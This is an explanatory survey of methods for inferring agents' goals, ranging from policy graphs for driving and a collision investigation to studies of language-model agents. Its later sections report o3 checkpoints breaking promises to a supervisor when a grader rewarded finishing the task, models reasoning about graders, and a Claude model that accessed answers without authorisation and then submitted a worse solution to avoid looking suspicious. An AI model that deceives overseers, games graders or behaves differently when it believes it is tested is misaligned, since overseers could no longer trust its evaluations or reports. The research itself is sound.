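Later in the same episode, the agent stood beside the delivery area holding soup but failed to deliver it. It kept turning back and forth and trying to interact with an onion on the counter. This state had not occurred in any of the 1,500 episodes. The graph showed the researchers where to look, but they had to work out the reason themselves. They suspect that the agent had learned to keep the counter clear so that plates could get through, and had never had to deal with an onion there while holding soup.

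### Drivers in real traffic

*Explaining Autonomous Vehicles with Intention-aware Policy Graphs* (Montese, Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to 830 street scenes, each about 20 seconds long, from nuScenes, a public dataset for research on self-driving cars. People were driving, so the graph describes human drivers rather than a self-driving program. Eleven predicates covered features such as speed, steering, lane position and whether a pedestrian was ahead. The desires included safe ones, such as stopping for pedestrians, and unsafe ones, such as ignoring a stop sign.

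At a threshold of 0.5, the observer could attribute at least one intention 75.7% of the time, with a 92.0% chance of fulfilment. Most of this came from keeping in lane, a desire that a driver fulfils by going straight, accelerating or braking while lined up with the lane. The figures for less routine behaviour are more informative:

| Desire | Coverage | Reliability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Any unsafe desire | 6.2% | 85.9% |
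| Ignore a stop sign | 3.2% | 90.2% |
| Stop or brake for pedestrians at a crossing | 1.0% | 83.6% |

The stop-sign figures depend on a broad definition, which may make them look more alarming than they are. A driver fulfils the desire to ignore a stop sign by doing anything other than braking or stopping while moving near one. A driver who coasts for half a second before stopping properly therefore fulfils both this desire and the opposite desire to stop. The data also didn't include the colour of traffic lights, so the researchers treated every light as red. At night, drivers never had an intention to stop at a stop sign or to ignore one, which may only mean that the night scenes came from areas without stop signs.

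In one scene, another car cut in and forced the driver to brake almost to a halt. The algorithm's explanation was that braking had a 20% chance of raising the score for a lane change to the left by 0.008. The obvious reason, avoiding a collision, wasn't on the list of desires. A person would see from the small numbers that this explanation is empty, but an automatic report might include it anyway. The plot of scores for the same scene was more useful. It showed the intention to change lanes appearing later than the actual manoeuvre, and the researchers traced the delay to a lane divider missing from the dataset's map.

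The driver in that scene wanted to change lanes and stay safe, but gave up changing lanes to stay safe. *Explaining Agent Intentions* (Montese, 2026) outlines work in progress on such priorities. It plans to infer from an agent's choices which desires the agent puts first, then map how those desires interact. Pursuing one intention may help another, hinder it or make no difference. This requires knowing which desires the agent is actively pursuing, and the intention score is not enough to determine that.

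### Separating aim from luck

The robot's score of 0.6 is the product of its probability of choosing the bridge (0.75) and the bridge's reliability (0.8). A robot that always took the bridge would also score 0.6 if the bridge worked only 60% of the time, so the score alone doesn't show how consistently a robot pursues the depot. An agent with no aim at all can also score highly. If both routes led to the depot nine times in ten, a robot that chose between them by tossing a coin would score 0.9. Similarly, in Overcooked, an agent that acted at random seemed to fulfil its intentions very reliably in a few states. It spent less than 0.1% of its time in those states, so its low coverage revealed the problem, but someone who asked about one of them would have got a confident and misleading answer.

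Montese acknowledges that the score mixes how much the agent wants an outcome with how easy the outcome is to achieve, and proposes comparing it with the "potential intention", the highest score the agent could reach if it chose every action with that desire in mind. At the junction the potential intention is 0.8, so the robot's score of 0.6 is lower than it could have been. For the robot with the less reliable bridge, the score and the potential intention are both 0.6.

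Cano Córdoba, Judson and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty*, had already published a measure that also takes the worst case into account. They model the environment as an MDP and the possible aim as a set of states. P_π(s) is the probability that the agent reaches that set from s under its own policy. P_max(s) and P_min(s) are the highest and lowest probabilities that any policy in a comparison set could achieve. They then define two quantities:

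$$\sigma(s)=P_{\max}(s)-P_{\min}(s),\qquad \rho(s)=\frac{P_\pi(s)-P_{\min}(s)}{P_{\max}(s)-P_{\min}(s)}$$

The scope of agency, σ, is how much difference the agent's behaviour could make. (It has nothing to do with the softmax temperature, which has the same symbol.) The intention-quotient, ρ, is 0 for an agent that does its best to avoid the outcome and 1 for an agent that does its best to bring it about. At the junction, the best policy always takes the bridge and the worst always takes the road:

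$$\sigma=0.8-0=0.8,\qquad \rho=\frac{0.6-0}{0.8-0}=0.75$$

The bridge's reliability cancels out, so the quotient is how often the robot chose the bridge. The robot that always used the less reliable bridge gets a quotient of 1. For the robot that tossed a coin between two equally good routes, the scope of agency is 0 and the quotient is undefined, so its score of 0.9 no longer counts as evidence.

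For a trace, which here is a sequence of states, the scope of agency is the average over the states. The quotient is a weighted average, in which states where the agent had more influence count for more:

$$\rho(\tau)=\frac{\sum_{s\in\tau}\sigma(s)\,\rho(s)}{\sum_{s\in\tau}\sigma(s)}$$

If the robot crosses the bridge and unloads, it also has full control at the depot, where it could refuse to unload. The scope of agency for the run is (0.8 + 1)/2 = 0.9, and the quotient is (0.8 × 0.75 + 1 × 1)/1.8 = 0.89. In their case study, Cano Córdoba and colleagues require an agency of at least 0.5 for any verdict. They then count a quotient of 0.75 or more as evidence of intention, and 0.25 or less as evidence against it. The robot's run comfortably qualifies as evidence of intention. Its choice at the junction, taken alone, has a quotient of exactly 0.75, with a standard error of 0.07 from 40 runs.

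The result also depends on which policies are compared. For a car, the researchers leave out policies that stop when nobody is near, because almost any driver would seem reckless compared with one who never moves. In the robot example, if the owner required the robot to take the bridge on at least half its runs, the lowest possible probability would be 0.4. The same behaviour would then have a quotient of (0.6 − 0.4)/(0.8 − 0.4) = 0.5.

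A middling quotient has several possible explanations. *Towards Responsible AI* (Cano Córdoba, 2025) lists three reasons why an agent that intends an outcome may fall short of the best policy: its training stopped too early, it was balancing several goals, or its model of the environment was slightly wrong. The robot that wanted the depot but wrongly distrusted the bridge took the bridge on 48% of its runs, so its quotient would be 0.48. A robot that tossed a coin would get 0.50. The measure therefore hardly distinguishes a robot with a clear preference and a false belief from one with no preference.

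### A collision at a crossing

Cano Córdoba and colleagues designed their measure for accident investigations, where it may matter whether a machine caused harm deliberately, negligently or by bad luck. They simulate a car that hits a pedestrian at a crossing when the road is slippery and a parked truck blocks the view. The model has about 120,000 states, and the outcome they examine is the collision.

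On the recorded trace, the car's quotient was 0.73 but its scope of agency was only 0.18. Once the car was on that road, even a careful driver might have hit the pedestrian, so the trace contained too little evidence for a verdict. The researchers then generated counterfactual scenarios, which are similar situations that didn't happen. They varied where the road was slippery and how much, how cautious the pedestrian was, and whether the truck was there. They added five scenarios at a time until they had enough evidence or 100 traces in total.

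With 20 scenarios added to the original trace, the average agency reached 0.50 and the quotient 0.84, which counted as evidence that the car was acting to hit the pedestrian. The new scenarios helped because they included situations where a different driver could have avoided the collision, and this one still behaved almost as badly as possible. The researchers also compared three driving policies, starting from the same recorded collision:

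| Policy | Traces analysed | Agency | Quotient | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 21 | 0.52 | 0.86 | evidence of intention |
| Second | 100 | 0.64 | 0.53 | not enough evidence |
| Third | 26 | 0.50 | 0.14 | evidence against intention |

The first policy is the one from the original investigation, in a separate run. The three policies were impossible to tell apart with any confidence in the recorded collision, but the counterfactual scenarios clearly separated them. Without independent evidence of what each policy was designed to do, the comparison can't show that the verdicts were right.

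A high quotient could also reflect a side effect. A car that never slows down for anyone because its only goal is to arrive early might behave much like one that is trying to hit people, and the quotient for collisions would be high for both. In ordinary language, the first car is reckless and only the second intends harm, a distinction an investigation would want to draw. Scenarios in which hitting the pedestrian required a detour would help tell them apart, because only the second car would take it. Cano Córdoba and colleagues claim to offer only incomplete evidence of intention, partly because a policy doesn't reveal what the agent believes.

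### What the best policy requires

An observer can calculate the intention score knowing only what the agent usually does and what usually follows. The quotient also requires P_max and P_min, which depend on every action the agent could have taken, but a policy graph has no edges for actions that never occurred, which is the coverage problem again.

The robot never enters the tunnel, so the record doesn't show how often the tunnel leads to the depot. If it does so 1% of the time, the bridge is still the best route and the quotient is 0.75. If it does so 99% of the time, P_max rises to 0.99 and the quotient falls to 0.6/0.99 = 0.61. An observer who uses a threshold of 0.75 therefore can't tell whether the robot meets it.

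A single recorded attempt can mislead the observer more than no attempt. Suppose the robot makes a 41st run through the tunnel and reaches the depot by luck. The graph now gives the tunnel a success rate of 100%, so P_max becomes 1. The robot has fulfilled the desire on 25 of 41 runs, so its quotient drops to 0.61. Potential intention has the same weakness when the observer calculates it from a graph, because taking a maximum tends to select estimates that are too high.

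Cano Córdoba and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the investigator has a correct model of the environment and the agent's complete policy. This assumption may be realistic for a manufacturer with a good simulator and the car's software. When an observer can only watch the agent, they suggest first reconstructing the policy with inverse reinforcement learning, but warn that the reconstruction must be accurate before anyone uses it to assign responsibility. If the observer has access to the environment, Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues propose sending the agent to explore the parts of the graph with little or no data.

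## Inferring the goals of language-model agents

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model reads a description of its situation and writes what to do next. An observer can fill gaps in the record of its behaviour much more easily than someone watching a mouse or another person's robot, because the observer can run the agent again from exactly the same situation or from a changed one. With access to the model's weights, the observer can also read its activations, the numbers it computes while producing an answer.

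### What the extra access settles

Strictly speaking, the agent's state is all the text it has received or written, since any of it could affect the next word. Two long histories are rarely identical, so an observer can't tabulate choices state by state without simplifying the state. One way to do this is to describe it with hand-written predicates, as in policy graphs. Another is to give the agent a new, complete description at every step and no history, so that a small state contains everything it knows about the task.

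Adding a given token (a word or word fragment) to a given text always produces the same longer text, so the observer has to estimate transition probabilities only where the agent uses tools or acts in an outside world.

Running the agent repeatedly removes most of the sampling error in the estimated policy. Under Hoeffding's inequality, getting within 0.05 required 738 bridge crossings, a modest number of runs for software. The observer can also start the agent in situations it would never reach by itself.

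However, even a perfectly known policy leaves the reward ambiguous. *Beyond Imitation* (2025) treats writing as an MDP in which each token is an action, and shows that a token's log-probability is its reward plus a shaping term. With γ = 1 and σ = 1, and if nothing after the answer matters, the shaping terms over a complete answer sum to a number that depends only on the prompt. So if the model gives one answer to a prompt twice as often as another, the more frequent answer has a total reward 0.69 higher. The policy doesn't determine how that total is divided among the tokens, or how the rewards of answers to different prompts compare.

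Changing the environment helps more, because behaviour in a second environment can distinguish between rewards that fit the first equally well. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, cite work by Amin and Singh showing that an observer who can design environments can in principle identify an agent's goal. They doubt that this carries over to language models, because the result assumes an agent that maximises and generalises perfectly. The bounds on predicting behaviour in new environments apply here too, although an observer can give a language model the long, artificial goals needed to extract its transition probabilities.

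Activations could supply evidence about beliefs that doesn't depend on the agent's preferences. If the robot's activations showed that it gave the bridge a 0.5 chance, the observer would set u(depot) to 4.20 rather than 2.62. But it is hard to show that the agent acts on the information the observer finds in the activations.

### Recovering the reward used in training

Developers often train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns to predict which answer they prefer. Training then moves the language model towards high-scoring answers, with a penalty β for drifting away from its original policy π₀. The ideal result is a new policy:

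$$\pi_E(\text{answer}\mid\text{prompt})\;\propto\;\pi_0(\text{answer}\mid\text{prompt})\,\exp\{R(\text{prompt},\text{answer})/\beta\}$$

Comparing the two policies factors out the grammar and habits the model already had. If training changes the probabilities of two answers from 10% each to 30% and 5%, the first probability triples and the second halves, so the answers' rewards differ by β log 6, or about 1.79β.

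In *IR³*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) recover a reward in this way from sampled answers alone. They train a neural network on sets of five answers to the same prompt, one from the trained model and four from the original, to score the trained model's answer highest. To check the result, they trained versions of Llama-2-7B, a small language model, on five known reward models. The recovered rewards ranked answers much as the true ones did (rank correlations of 0.81 to 0.89) and gave the higher score to the same answer in 84 to 88% of pairs.

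Beigi and colleagues then trained new models on the recovered rewards. GPT-4, used as a judge, chose a new model's answers over those of the model it was meant to reproduce in 46 to 49% of comparisons, where 50% would mean they were equally good. An existing method that learns no separate reward copied the policy slightly better, so the advantage of recovering a reward is that someone can inspect it. For a model biased towards long answers, they traced part of the reward to padding, restatement and needless caveats. This required about 100 to 500 labelled examples of the bad behaviour, so someone already had to know what to look for.

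These conditions were favourable because the models gave single answers and their training had aimed at the formula that the method inverts. Even then, other rewards may fit equally well. In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) saved 60 versions of a reward while fitting it to a model trained to avoid toxic language. Eight of them distinguished toxic from harmless text about equally well, but some mainly penalised toxic text while others mainly rewarded harmless text.

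Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Auditor*, use Bayesian IRL to keep the whole range of rewards that fit the model's behaviour. They treat each answer as one decision, so they don't have to divide the reward among tokens, and they measure how much the range narrows with each batch of data. The range can still narrow around a wrong reward, because they consider only weighted sums of fixed text features.

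A recovered reward summarises how training changed the model's answers, but it can't show why the model gives those answers. A model that keeps its answers short to help readers and one that does so to please whoever scores it could write identical text, and we would recover the same reward from both.

### Decoding an agent's map of a maze

Arghal and colleagues examined an agent's internals to find out whether its errors came from wrong beliefs. The agent was GPT-OSS-20B, one of the models that Gusmão and colleagues tested on recognising others' goals. It was given a complete text map of a grid and had to reach a marked square, one move at a time. The grids had 7 to 15 squares on each side and ranged from open floors to mazes. The agent attempted each grid ten times.

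The agent's moves matched the optimal policy 97% of the time on the smallest grids and 79% of the time on the largest. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping its start and goal, made no significant difference, which suggests that the agent was responding to the task and not to incidental features of the layout.

A useless key did change the agent's behaviour. When a grid contained a key but no door, the agent picked up the key in 17% of runs, and three quarters of its non-optimal moves were towards the key. When two equally short routes led to the goal and one contained a key, it collected the key in 67% of runs. An observer who fitted rewards to these runs would conclude that the agent wanted keys. Arghal and colleagues suspect that it had learned to associate keys with progress in games. An observer can't tell from behaviour alone whether to call this tendency a preference or a bias,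 which is the problem Armstrong and Mindermann described.

A small network, called a probe, was trained to decode the agent's beliefs. It predicts what is in a square from the agent's activations and the square's coordinates. Before the agent began its written reasoning, the probe was correct about 70% of the time. It usually placed the agent and the goal within two squares of their true positions, but was poor at finding walls. Another decoder used the activations to predict the agent's next move, and was correct 42% of the time before the reasoning and 66% after it, compared with 25% for guessing. Information about the map was harder to decode after the reasoning than before it.

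They then worked out the best moves on each decoded map. If a move was wrong in the real grid but right on the decoded map, the agent may have been pursuing its goal with a false belief about the grid.

| Wall density | Moves optimal in the real grid | Moves optimal on the decoded map | Errors that fit the decoded map |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | 94.5% | 89.1% | 88.4% |
| 0.4 | 88.9% | 90.0% | 82.4% |
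| 0.6 | 87.3% | 80.3% | 49.6% |
| 0.8 | 84.4% | 75.4% | 47.8% |
| 1.0 (maze) | 66.6% | 65.8% | 37.4% |

Averaged over the grid sizes, 58% of errors fit the decoded map. In a typical position one or two of the four moves are good, so a map unrelated to the real grid would match a quarter to a half of the errors by chance. The result is well above that range for open grids, but not for mazes, where the agent made most of its mistakes.

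The decoded map also may not be what the agent believed. Across grid sizes, the real grid accounted for 87% of the agent's moves and the decoded map for only 83%. Arghal and colleagues think the decoded map did worse because they reduced a blurred map to one position for the agent and one for the goal. When they allowed several candidate positions, the decoded maps accounted for more moves than the real grid did, but allowing more candidates makes it easier for any map to match the moves.

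### The gap between belief and action

Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, asked whether the same model acts on the information it has. They recorded 200 runs on one 9-by-9 grid with a locked door and a key, and analysed 3,194 decisions. At each decision, they also made the model choose before writing any reasoning.

Their method combines two estimates. Probes turn the activations into a probability q(s) for each possible state, covering the agent's position, whether it has the key and whether the door is open. A simple form of IRL, which compares actions only by the square they lead to, estimates the value g of each state from the model's choices. If s_a is the state that action a leads to from s, the belief-action gap for a chosen action a is:

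$$\max_{a'}\mathbb{E}_{q}\big[g(s_{a'})\big]-\mathbb{E}_{q}\big[g(s_{a})\big]$$

It measures how much value the agent gave up compared with the best action given its own beliefs. For example, suppose the robot is 80% sure that the bridge is open, and values the depot at 3, the market at 1 and a closed bridge at 0. Taking the bridge is then worth 2.4 and taking the road 1, so taking the road has a gap of 1.4. Okcu and colleagues also calculate how much the agent would gain by knowing the state for certain. The robot would gain 0.2, because it could then take the road whenever the bridge was closed.

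| Average over all decisions | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Belief-action gap | 0.467 | 0.268 |
| Value of knowing the state | 0.214 | 0.314 |
| Uncertainty of the decoded belief (entropy) | 1.494 | 2.085 |

Okcu and colleagues conclude that reasoning brings actions into line with beliefs without making the beliefs sharper. Less certain beliefs could also produce this pattern. If the robot's belief in the bridge drops from 80% to 50%, the bridge is worth 1.5, and the gap for the same road trip shrinks to 0.5, while the value of knowing the state rises from 0.2 to 0.5. The robot's action and preferences haven't changed. The estimated values are also weak predictors. On states left out of the fitting, they predicted the model's action 29% of the time before reasoning and 45% after it, compared with 25% for guessing. A large gap may therefore mean only that the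 observer's estimated values are wrong.

Other parts of the study are more convincing. The researchers stopped the model at many points in its reasoning and made it choose an action. Its preferred action typically settled about halfway through, after changing six times on average. At some of these points, they also asked the model factual questions about its situation. Across 682 changes of preferred action, an answer switched between right and wrong only 14 times. In three cases they give as illustrations, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its way and still walked into it.

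So both kinds of failure seem to occur, but neither study gives a reliable figure for how often. They also leave open whether the decoded information drives the choice. Okcu and colleagues found a place in the activations from which they could predict how decided the model was. Pushing the activations there towards a particular action succeeded 3.6% of the time, the same as pushing in a random direction. Adding one sentence to the text asserting that the runner-up action was correct had a much larger effect. It always switched the model's choice when the model gave its original choice a probability below 0.7, and it did so in 62.5% of cases even when that probability was at least 0.95. Because one added sentence can change the choice so easily, the choice is weak evidence of a lasting goal.

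### Teaching a model what its grader wants

During reinforcement learning, an automated grader scores what a model does. A model that tries to please the grader behaves the same as one that tries to do what its developers intend, as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) told these models apart by controlling what they believed, so that their choices would reveal their preferences. A longer paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), gives the details.

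They generated thousands of documents, such as news articles, memos and academic papers, describing a world in which the grader rewards single quotation marks in computer code, for example, while OpenAI's leadership insists on double ones. They then trained one copy of a model on these documents and another copy on documents with the two preferences swapped. The documents describe what each party wants but never show a model complying, so the model can't simply imitate what it reads. The measure is the difference between the copies in how often they show some feature f:

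$$\text{gap}=\text{rate}_f(\text{grader wants }f,\text{ other party doesn't})-\text{rate}_f(\text{other party wants }f,\text{ grader doesn't})$$

A positive gap means that the model follows the grader's preference over the other party's. The documents need to describe conflicting preferences, because a model may otherwise follow one party's preference in order to please another. This happened in a preliminary version, in which the documents described only one party's preference. A model that the researchers had trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law favoured a certain coding style, reasoned that the leadership must want to follow EU law, and adopted the style.

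To validate the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three models, one to please the user, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each model was trained to please. On the other three sets of tasks, it wrongly suggested that the user-pleasing model slightly favoured the grader. The researchers attribute this error to that model's training, since the model they started from already leaned towards the grader.

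They then applied the method to four checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 (copies saved at different stages of training). The training run aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the gap in the grader's favour grew during training, while gaps between the other parties changed comparatively little. The growth was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks, but results were mixed on the other two.

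A second experiment replaced coding style with honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, which it needed to finish its task. The table shows how often it broke the promise:

| What the documents taught | Early checkpoint | Late checkpoint |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Grader rewards finishing the task, leadership wants honesty | 40% | 87% |
| Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished | 24% | 9% |

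Let w be how much more weight the model gives to the grader's wishes than to the leadership's, and let b be its general tendency to break the promise. Under a softmax policy with σ = 1, the log odds of breaking it are b + w in the first row and b − w in the second. Subtracting the second from the first leaves 2w, which gives w = 0.37 for the early checkpoint and 2.1 for the late one. As usual, σ is uncertain, but it would have had to fall more than fivefold to produce the increase by itself.

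At the late checkpoint, 87% was close to the model's rate before it saw any documents. Being told that the grader rewards finishing the task hardly changed its behaviour, but being told that the grader rewards honesty changed it drastically. The early and late checkpoints differed in a similar way in a test about falsifying reports. Højmark and colleagues conclude that the later model's honesty depends on what it thinks earns reward. They don't claim to know whether it values the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else.

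Seeking that approval may also be only one of several similar motives. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* warns that focusing on AIs that care about reward would miss similar motivations that are at least as plausible and carry different risks. This is the problem of the incomplete goal list again, because the experiment compares only the parties that its designers thought of.

### Goals left over from earlier training

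Developers usually know how they trained a model, and that history may help predict what it will pursue in unfamiliar settings. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tested this on small maze-running networks, which are much simpler than language models. They trained each agent to reach an object of a particular colour and shape, and trained many of them on a second object afterwards. Then they put pairs of objects in new mazes and recorded which one each agent reached first.

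The agents had fairly consistent preferences. Each object was given a score for each agent, and these scores correctly predicted, for 90% of the pairs left out of the fitting, which object the agent would choose more often. Goals from the first stage of training often persisted after the second.

Their explanation is that an agent learns a value for each feature, and that training raises the total value of the current goal's features to a fixed level. In a simplified version, all features are equally easy to learn and the level is 4. Training on a red cross makes red and cross worth 2 each. If the next goal is a red ring, its redness already makes it worth 2, so red and ring gain only 1 each. Cross is still worth 2 and ring is worth 1, so the agent prefers a black cross to a black ring even though its latest goal was a ring. If it had been trained on the red ring first, it would prefer the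 black ring.

The full model uses 57 fitted parameters for 298 agents. When Brown and Young fitted it only to agents with one stage of training, it also predicted the preferences of agents with two. A version that ignored the order of the stages did almost as well, so order mattered less than the example suggests. Language models go through more stages, and nobody has a list of the features they might come to value, so the method is not ready to use on them. The results do show that training history can help to predict choices that behaviour in familiar settings does not determine.

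### When the model recognises the test

All these experiments are tests, and a model may behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested. If a model believed that every honesty test rewards honesty and every real job rewards finishing, it could behave like the late o3 checkpoint at 9% in the tests and at 87% in real use. More tests of the same kind would not reveal this difference, because the relevant part of the state, whether the model believes it is being tested, would be the same in all of them.

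There is good evidence that models reason about graders. When Højmark and colleagues stated the grader's preference in the prompt, one model identified the statement as a trap and sided with OpenAI's leadership. Another wrote that it should choose users because graders would reward that. The researchers picked these transcripts by hand, so they show only that such reasoning happens. On tests designed to provoke it, the o3 checkpoints reasoned about graders in 30 to 32% of transcripts.

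Højmark and colleagues also cite Anthropic's reports on its own models. A version of Claude Mythos gained unauthorised access to the correct answers and submitted a worse solution, reasoning that a perfect score would look suspicious. Claude Opus 4.8 showed internal signs of being aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model's own text mentioned grading.

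One reply is to implant the belief through training documents instead of prompts, as Højmark and colleagues did, because the model is then less likely to question it. They searched all the resulting transcripts and found no clear case of a model suspecting that someone had implanted its beliefs. But a model can still suspect that the task is a test. In one transcript, the late checkpoint wondered whether it was in a test of honesty, decided that unit tests would determine its score, and broke its promise. Models might also learn to distrust such documents if developers began using them routinely.

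Another reply is that recognising a test doesn't always invalidate the measurement. To test whether a model serves its grader, the model has to believe that a grader exists, and the experiment varies what it believes the grader wants. The result then describes only how the model behaves when it expects to be scored. Højmark and colleagues accept a limit of this kind, since they treat reward-seeking as a property of a model on a particular set of tasks rather than a fixed trait.

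Reading a model's activations can reveal that it recognises something it doesn't mention. According to Højmark and colleagues, Anthropic found that altering Claude Fable 5's internal representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour, which is stronger evidence than reading activations alone. But the failed edits in Okcu and colleagues' grid show that an observer can't count on finding a representation that controls the action.

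The remaining question is what a model does when it expects no grader. Højmark and colleagues suggest that their method could measure other dispositions that awareness of a test would normally distort. One such experiment would teach one copy of a model that nobody ever scores a certain kind of work and another copy that somebody always does, then compare how the two copies do that work.
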